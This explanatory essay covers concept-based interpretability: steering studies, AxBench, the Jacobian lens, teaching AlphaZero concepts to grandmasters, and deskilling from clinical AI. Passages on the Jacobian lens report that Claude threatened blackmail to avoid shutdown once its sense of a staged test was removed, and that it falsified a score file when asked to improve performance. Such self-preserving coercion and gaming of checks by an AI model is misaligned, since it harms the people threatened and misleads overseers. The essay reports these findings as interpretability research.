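The best-known demonstration of steering is Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic briefly offered to the public in May 2024. Researchers fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value in one of the company's models, and the model kept bringing up the bridge in answers about other things. This showed that a feature can control what a model writes, but a model that keeps bringing up a bridge is not much use for practical tasks such as writing to a landlord.

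If α is too large, the text becomes repetitive or incoherent, probably because the later layers receive activations unlike any they normally process. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering methods in *AxBench* and found that stronger steering made models worse at following the user's request, for every method whose strength they varied. When they steered at earlier layers, the concept itself also became less evident beyond a certain strength. A slider for α therefore needs a maximum well below the point where the model's output breaks down.

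### What 190 readers noticed

Diallo and colleagues wanted to know whether people could perceive the effects of steering, which researchers had mostly measured with software. They had a version of Meta's Llama 3 respond to 19 prompts, one of which asked it to comment on a customer's review of a business. For each prompt, they steered the response towards each of six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35. Each of 190 people read the 48 resulting texts for one prompt. They rated each text from 0 to 7 on how strongly it conveyed each emotion and how comprehensible it was.

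| Emotion | Average rating without steering | Average rating at the highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Readers clearly noticed the steering for five of the six emotions. The texts generally became harder to understand above a strength of about 0.15, so few writers would want the highest strength. Joy had already peaked, at 4.63, at a strength of 0.30. Only the lowest four of the eight settings were safely within the range where texts stayed clear, and one of those four was no steering.

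Steering failed for surprise even though Diallo and colleagues had 5,839 comments expressing it. They had only 814 expressing fear, which was among the easiest emotions to steer. A developer could thus build a slider labelled "surprise" from thousands of good examples and find that it doesn't work.

Steering towards anger also made the texts seem sadder and more disgusted. As with the open mouth in the smile vector, the writer has to decide whether this is a side effect or part of the concept. An automatic emotion classifier detected less of this overlap than the readers did, so a developer who relied on the classifier to audit the sliders could miss some of it.

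Readers also disagreed with one another. For the five emotions that responded to steering, the reliability of a single reader's ratings was between 0.24 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging the ratings of ten readers raised it to between 0.71 and 0.87. The results are therefore fairly dependable for readers in general, but a letter to a landlord has one reader, who may read mild annoyance as fury.

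The study measured only perception. Participants didn't write anything or control the strength, and they didn't see texts the model wrote when given an instruction such as "sound angrier". To measure performance, researchers could have people write difficult letters using either a slider or typed instructions, then ask recipients which letters they would prefer to receive.

### Eight specialists with sliders

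Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, let people do the steering themselves, but on an image model rather than a language model. They knew of only two earlier works that had measured outcomes for users of steering: the emotion study and a twelve-person evaluation of ConceptViz, a tool for exploring concepts in language models. They describe the ConceptViz evaluation as mostly about usability.

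The study's participants were eight machine learning researchers and engineers, seven of whom had never used steering. While thinking aloud, each spent about 40 minutes finding and correcting two faults in CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. In one task, words placed over a picture misled the model, for example into answering "zebra" when the right answer was "banana". In the other, changing the person in a picture from a man to a woman shifted the model's guess about their job towards lower-status work, such as from doctor to nurse.

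The participants used a web tool called SemanticLens, which splits CLIP's activity into features with a sparse autoencoder. For each feature it displays a description, pictures that strongly activate it, and an estimate of how much it contributed to the answer:

> contribution = activation × (change in the answer's score per unit of activation)

Participants first looked for the fault using only this information. Then they got a slider for each feature, with values of m from −1 to 1:

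> new activation = old activation × (1 + m)

Setting the slider to −1 removes the feature, and setting it to 1 doubles it. Because the slider multiplies the feature's current value, it can't add a feature that the model has missed completely, whose value is zero. The birdwatcher could not have used this slider to switch on "striped chest".

All eight participants corrected both faults, taking an average of 2.1 attempts for the misleading words and 1.5 for the gender bias. Unlike the emotion study, this one measured performance on a task, but the task was easy. Participants could see the correct answer beside each picture, so they could keep moving sliders until the model's answer matched. One participant corrected the effect of the misleading words on the fourth attempt without realizing that the words were the problem.

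The study also had no comparison group, and every participant studied the pictures first without the sliders and then with them. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain some of the changes. They also note that both faults were visible in the pictures themselves. One participant asked for a case they "genuinely could not figure out" unaided, which would be a better test.

The interviews are more informative about how people reasoned. Without the sliders, participants had only the features' descriptions and estimated contributions to guess which ones mattered. With the sliders, all eight tested at least one guess by changing a feature and observing the result, and six based their trust on what they observed. This is a better reason for trust than finding an explanation plausible, since people in Bansal and colleagues' experiment found explanations persuasive even when the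 AI was wrong. Still, if removing a feature corrects a mistake in one picture, the feature contributed to that mistake but may not cause similar ones in other pictures. Five participants pointed out such limits without being asked, while one called a successful correction proof of their hypothesis.

Seven participants tried suppressing suspicious features, and only two tried strengthening the right ones. Labarta and colleagues suspect that the tool encouraged suppression by ranking features by how much they contributed to the wrong answer. Only one person understood what the sliders did. Others thought, for instance, that the sliders changed the model's weights or trained it further.

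Three participants worried that changing one feature would affect others, and three worried that a correction for one picture wouldn't work for the rest. Two thought that too much steering might make the whole model worse. For example, suppressing a "woman" feature might correct "nurse" to "doctor" for one picture but also make the model worse at finding photographs of women. One participant proposed showing users a score for the effect on the whole model, so that they could decide whether a local correction was worth making.

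### Typing an instruction instead

Prompting already gives people an interface for changing concepts in a language model's output. The tenant can type "make this more formal" without a vector, an autoencoder or access to the model's activations. If prompting works as well as steering, a slider for formality adds little.

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts. They gave two of Google's Gemma 2 models ordinary requests and tried to make the answers include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept. The fine-tuning methods trained Gemma further on examples containing the concept, and the steering methods changed Gemma's activations.

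A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the request (r) and being fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

> score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't do well by mentioning the bridge in every sentence and ignoring the request. These were the average scores:

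| Method | Score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT, the best version) | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA, a common version) | 0.615 |
| Steering with a specially trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
| Steering with a difference of means | 0.239 |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Prompting also improved more with model size. Its average score rose from 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter model, while the difference of means scored 0.24 on both. If this pattern continued, steering would be even further behind on the much larger models people now use, but AxBench didn't test any.

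The benchmark may exaggerate the gap. A language model wrote the prompts, which may have been better than what a hurried tenant would type. A language model also judged the results. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering for emotions, and its authors served as the human raters. Their ratings broadly agreed with those of a language model but showed smaller differences between methods. Jørgensen and Hansen also found cases where AxBench's judge gave a concept score of zero to text that was plainly about the concept.

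### Better names for the features

The sparse autoencoders in AxBench were also at a disadvantage because an automatic process labeled their features. Wu and colleagues say this process tends to describe particular words and miss broader ideas, so a feature might have steered well towards something other than what its label described.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by naming features from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. They named a feature "baseball" if it was active in most posts tagged "baseball" and mainly in those posts. They kept only the 50 best matches that met their other conditions, including that the feature seemed likely to influence the model's output. On several of the sites, steering with these features did about as well as AxBench's LoRA fine-tuning. Prompting was still better overall, but its lead on the concept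 score had mostly disappeared.

This is good evidence that poor labels accounted for much of the autoencoders' low score, but weaker evidence that steering would suit a person with a particular concept in mind. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and needed a feature for it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any tag that no feature matched well. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, steering didn't improve (0.157, compared with 0.165). The tenant also starts with a concept, formality, so a well-labelled feature for baseball wouldn't help her.

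Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, so they see more value in it for research than for products. They don't recommend replacing prompts with it.

### What a slider could add

Diallo and colleagues argue that steering gives people finer control, because α is a number they can raise or lower gradually, while instructions such as "slightly more formal" are vague. This is a reasonable argument for a slider, but their results show that its useful range can be short. People can also adjust a draft gradually by typing "a bit less than that". Neither their study nor AxBench had people try to reach the same target with both steering and written instructions, so the advantage is unproven.

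Steering may also help with styles that are hard to put into words. Someone who likes how her grandmother wrote letters might not be able to describe the style, but she could compute a vector from the letters, just as the designer could from fonts that reminded her of railway posters. Diallo and colleagues make this argument too, though the six emotions they studied all had names. She could also paste several of the letters into a prompt and ask for another in the same style. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, the best version of prompting included examples, so a fair test would compare a vector with a prompt containing the same letters.

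A different reply is that finding concepts inside a model lets people inspect what it represents, which typing instructions does not. AxBench supports this to some extent. Wu and colleagues measured how well each method recognised texts that contained a concept, scoring it by the chance that it ranked such a text above one without the concept, so guessing would score 0.5. The difference of means, a simple vector that did badly at steering, scored 0.942, slightly above the 0.929 for asking a language model directly. A developer might use it to monitor a model that users steer only by typing.

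### When a feature's name is wrong

A writer who steers a model with a formality slider can read the text and judge whether it has become more formal. But someone who checks an answer by reading the concept label "legal precedent" beside it has to trust that the label describes what the model represented.

In AxBench, sparse autoencoder features chosen by their existing labels scored 0.695 for concept detection. When Wu and colleagues instead used labelled examples to choose features for the same concepts, the score rose to 0.917. The autoencoders evidently contained features that tracked many of these concepts, but people relying on the existing labels would often have chosen the wrong ones.

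A label can also be partly right. Suppose a collection contains 200 posts about baseball, and a feature labelled "baseball" is active in 50 posts, 40 of which are about baseball. The label is right for 80 per cent of the posts where the feature is active. But the feature is inactive in the other 160 baseball posts, so someone who took its absence to mean "not about baseball" would misclassify them. The feature may respond only to professional leagues, which a reader couldn't tell from the label but might learn from the passages that activate it. In Labarta and colleagues' study, seven of the eight participants valued the example pictures, and four criticised the written descriptions as confusing.

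Changing a feature also tests its name. If raising the "baseball" feature makes the model write about baseball, the name describes at least part of what the feature does. Even if every name were right, the features would give an incomplete picture of the model, because sparse autoencoders may miss some concepts and can't rebuild an activation exactly. The part they fail to rebuild still affects the output.

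### Concepts a model can put into words

If a person asks the model to explain its answer instead of using the features, the explanation can leave out things that affected the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gives some of the clearest recent evidence for this, using a method that also avoids the naming problem.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activation in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, either immediately or later. To find these directions, they measured how small changes at each layer affect the model's final layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. Applying J to an activation h gives a probability for every token:

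> word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's table for turning its final activation into scores for words, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable words serve as a readable list of concepts, and nobody has to guess what to call each concept because each direction corresponds to a word from the start.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes an experiment in which Claude completed the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the researchers found it partway through the calculation using the lens. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6, so the concept was part of how the model reached its answer.

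In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and had a chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in the ordinary test, where the lens picked up "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related concepts, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. The model seems to have behaved well partly because it represented the situation as staged, which someone reading only its emails could easily have missed.

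These experiments show that a written answer can omit a concept that influenced it. They don't measure how often a model's explanations are wrong, and some of its reports are accurate. When the researchers added a concept such as "lightning" to the model's activations and asked what it detected, the model named the right concept in most trials.

The model's reports appear to draw on only a small part of its activity. Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into a part built from a few word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the vectors, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. The lens is therefore good for finding what a model could report, but a concept can affect the output without appearing in the lens.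 In one test, the model correctly continued a sentence with an adjective, though "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the question asked for the part of speech.

For the same reason, an edit can have less effect than a user would expect from its label. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This is another exception to the fourth premise of the case for concept interfaces, because a user who had changed the language to French would expect the next sentence to be in French.

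In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model's layers.

The words the lens does find still need interpreting. In one audit, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the score file instead, and the lens picked up "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Anthropic takes this as a sign of what the model was doing, which is plausible given what it was typing. But programmers also use "data manipulation" for honest work, so the same word might appear while a model is sorting a spreadsheet. To find out whether such lists of words help people check a model's work, researchers could give reviewers a mix of honest and dishonest transcripts, show the words to only half of the reviewers, and count both the deceptions they catch and the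 false accusations they make.

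## Teaching chess grandmasters concepts found in AlphaZero

Most of the studies so far measured how well people did while a model was helping them. Chess players can train with a computer but must play tournaments without one, so the test of their training is how well they play alone. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach four of the world's best players ideas extracted from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). An earlier version appeared as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

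AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that it still learned to represent many concepts that human players use. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, so unlike the concepts in the earlier cases, it doesn't need a name.

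### Finding a concept nobody can give examples of

The designer who made a serif control for the font tool chose the examples herself, so she had to know what serifs were. Nobody can pick out chess positions that show a concept they don't know, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's preferences to get contrasting examples.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and rates positions, with a search that follows possible moves and replies. From any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero chooses and others that it rejects. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally. For the rest, they assumed that some concept explained the choice, such as more active pieces.

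They then looked for a concept vector v that fits the preference:

> minimise the sum of the absolute values in v, such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's internal activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of the rejected line. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. Keeping the sum small leaves most of the numbers in v at zero, which makes the vector more likely to represent a single concept. A vector of all zeros would trivially satisfy the condition, so a working version has to exclude it. If the concept is something the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

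Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers. The preferred line produces (3, 1) and then (4, 2), while the rejected line produces (1, 2) and then (2, 3). The vector (1, 0) qualifies because the first number is higher in the preferred line at both steps. The vector (0, 1) compares the second numbers and fails at the first step, because 1 is less than 2. Schut and colleagues searched two layers with 16,384 numbers each, so many vectors could fit a single pair of lines. They narrowed the choice by comparing the preferred line with several rejected ones.

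### Keeping the concepts that are teachable and new

Many vectors found this way represent ideas that players already know, or fit only one position. To make unfamiliar ideas more likely, the researchers used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on chess's Elo rating scale, so the stronger one should score about 61 per cent against the other. The differences between them came from what AlphaZero learned late in its training.

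The next filter tested whether another AI could learn each concept. For each vector, Schut and colleagues found more positions, called prototypes, in which it explained AlphaZero's preference. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions. They trained the student on some prototypes and tested it on others. It improved much less when trained instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

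Finally, they checked whether each concept was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between grandmasters. They ran both sets of games through AlphaZero's network, extracted the main directions of activity for each set, and tried to rebuild the concept vector from them:

> novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this number was positive however many directions they used, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both tests.

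A positive novelty score doesn't prove that no human knows the concept, because the score is only a comparison. An idea that a few grandmasters understand but rarely get to play could also score positive. The four players solved a quarter of the puzzles before they had studied anything.

### Testing the grandmasters

All four players had held a world championship title or held one at the time. Each worked on three or four concepts, 13 in total, and no two players had the same set. The test had three phases:

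1. The player tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play.
3. The player tried new puzzles for the same concepts, without AlphaZero's help.

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles. That total seems to include the second phase's repeats, in which case each player saw 24 to 32 different positions.

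In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to g5, provoking a pawn move that weakened the shelter around Black's king, and then retreated it to e3. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade beginners learn to avoid, and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

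| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would match a score of 7 of 16.) The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

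### How much the result shows

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it is too small to show more than that. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain overwhelmingly significant, but that error is too small to fit their counts. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. Even if the gains were spread as evenly as those counts permit, the standard error across concepts would be at least 0.32, and the p-value would be about 0.02 at best. The evidence is weaker still when counted by player. All four improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to improve or get worse.

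The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's lines, or after studying lines unrelated to the concept. Only the AI student's improvement could be compared with a baseline, the effect of random positions. The grandmasters may therefore have done better on the later puzzles because those puzzles were easier, which can happen by chance with four puzzles per concept.

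The players may instead have learned something more general from seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, such as to look for a stranger move because the natural one is usually wrong in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely with players who routinely search for hidden ideas. However, when they trained the AI student on one concept's positions, its choices in random positions also improved. Those positions evidently taught it more than the one concept, which is some reason to take the more general explanation seriously. Giving half the grandmasters AlphaZero's lines from a different concept would have distinguished the two explanations.

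An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so agreement with it is a sensible measure of good play in these positions. But the study didn't measure whether the players went on to win more games.

### Concepts without names

The players never saw a label or a description of a concept. Schut and colleagues used examples partly because a written explanation could be wrong and because chess players are used to learning from themed puzzles. Afterwards, Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind the bishop move as having to do with exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims while improving the position of one's own pieces. They also compared the concept's vector with known concepts and found a link with space, the amount of the board a player controls, but they concede that it may not be clear what the example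 positions have in common.

This is a difficulty for any interface built only from concepts people already have. A concept bottleneck model of chess would have to express everything through a list of familiar terms, such as king safety and control of the centre. Anything AlphaZero has learned beyond that list would either be lost, as the foot shapes were when the robot classifier's list omitted them, or be encoded in the values of the listed concepts. Showing the researchers' description next to a move wouldn't help much, because that description fits many ordinary chess plans.

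Examples can teach people a concept that has no name, but people can do less with a concept learned this way. The grandmasters could not change anything in AlphaZero. To correct or adjust the concept, a player would first have to recognise when it was present, which the study did not test. The researchers could have tested this by asking players to sort a mix of positions from two concepts. If players could do so after training, the concept would be ready for use in an interface, under any name. The third premise of the case for concept interfaces, that people can judge the concepts, would then depend on what people have had a chance to learn as well as on what they already know.

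### A model that teaches through conversation

Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero during the second phase, to find out why it rejected them. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), whose first author, Been Kim, also worked on the chess study, takes this idea further. It defines "agentic interpretability" as a language model actively helping a person understand it over several turns of conversation, using a picture of what the person knows and where they are confused.

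Kim and colleagues imagine a chess tutor, a version of AlphaZero that can talk. The tutor detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring. It then introduces a new concept, "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just beyond what the player can manage alone, and answers questions about them. The invented name lets the player and the model refer to something chess has no word for. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that adds such words to a language model's vocabulary, including one for what the model itself counts as a good answer.

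The paper is an argument for a research programme and contains no experiment. It also concedes several limits:

- The method relies on a cooperative model. A deceptive one could mislead the person, so Kim and colleagues think direct inspection of a model's internals may suit high-stakes safety work better.
- Conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete account of a model, and may miss important behaviour.
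- Models often don't know why they behave as they do. The experiments with the Jacobian lens point the same way, since a model's reports seemed to draw on only a small part of its activity.
- Results are expensive to obtain and hard to replicate, because the person's replies shape the explanation and no two conversations are alike.

They have partial answers to some of these. Researchers could question a model while changing its internal activity, so that a deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with what they observe. Other language models could replace people in early tests. At the end of a conversation, the model could write a summary for others to examine, although the summary may repeat the model's mistakes.

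The most useful part of the proposal for judging such a tutor is how it would test the learner. If the model can classify positions by whether a concept applies, the learner should be able to predict its classifications of new positions. If it can't, researchers can check whether the learner's rating goes up. Both measures are better than asking learners whether the explanation helped, because people in earlier experiments readily accepted explanations of wrong answers.

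### Whether people keep the skill

Some evidence from simpler games suggests that explanations in terms of concepts can improve people's play. In *State2Explanation* (Das and colleagues, 2023), a program linked situations and moves to concept-based explanations in Connect 4, where players try to line up four discs, and Lunar Lander, where they land a simulated spacecraft. People who received the explanations did significantly better at the task, and the program that played the games learned faster with them. This is encouraging for teaching, but both games are far easier to explain than AlphaZero's chess. To count as a lasting skill, an improvement would also have to last until a later test without the explanations.

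The best-known evidence that assistance can erode skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can point out suspicious spots. According to Scimex, numerous trials have shown that doctors find more adenomas with this help. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how the same kind of doctor performed without it.

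*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI into routine use. The researchers looked back at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

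This was an observational study, so something else that changed between the two periods could explain the fall. Nobody randomly assigned centres to adopt AI or wait, so we can't tell what would have happened without it. The review mentions general trends over time, seasonal variation and differences between the patients as possible causes.

Differences in patients' age and sex probably don't explain the fall in detection, because it did not shrink when the researchers adjusted for both. Calculated from the raw figures, the odds of detection after AI was introduced were 0.73 times the odds before, and the adjusted ratio was 0.69. The adjustment was important because age and sex matter a great deal for detection. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. Another review, *Artificial intelligence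 in advanced endoscopic imaging*, also notes that the fall occurred even though the patients and procedures in the later period should have favoured more detection.

The study included 1,443 examinations but only 19 doctors, so a large change in a few doctors could have moved the average. The Decoder points out that it also covered only one AI system and only highly experienced doctors.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have been just as able to recognise an adenoma but searched less carefully because they had become used to the system pointing out suspicious spots. Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that continuous exposure "might" reduce detection, and suggested an effect on doctors' behaviour. If the doctors had only become careless, a few reminders might be enough, but they would need practice to regain a lost skill.

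Later research is mixed. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the findings of a study by Okumura and colleagues on colonoscopy with AI a "reassuring signal". Experience could also matter, since a trainee who always has AI may never acquire a skill that an older colleague merely stops using. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial that included doctors with different levels of experience.

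The grandmasters also had to commit to a move before they saw AlphaZero's, and then had to manage without it, whereas a doctor whose screen highlights a growth doesn't have to find it first. Experts quoted by The Decoder recommend that doctors regularly practice without AI, which would resemble the grandmasters' routine and show hospitals how well their doctors currently perform unaided. But unlike chess puzzles, this practice involves patients, and if AI does help doctors find more adenomas, they will miss some during these sessions that they would have found with it.
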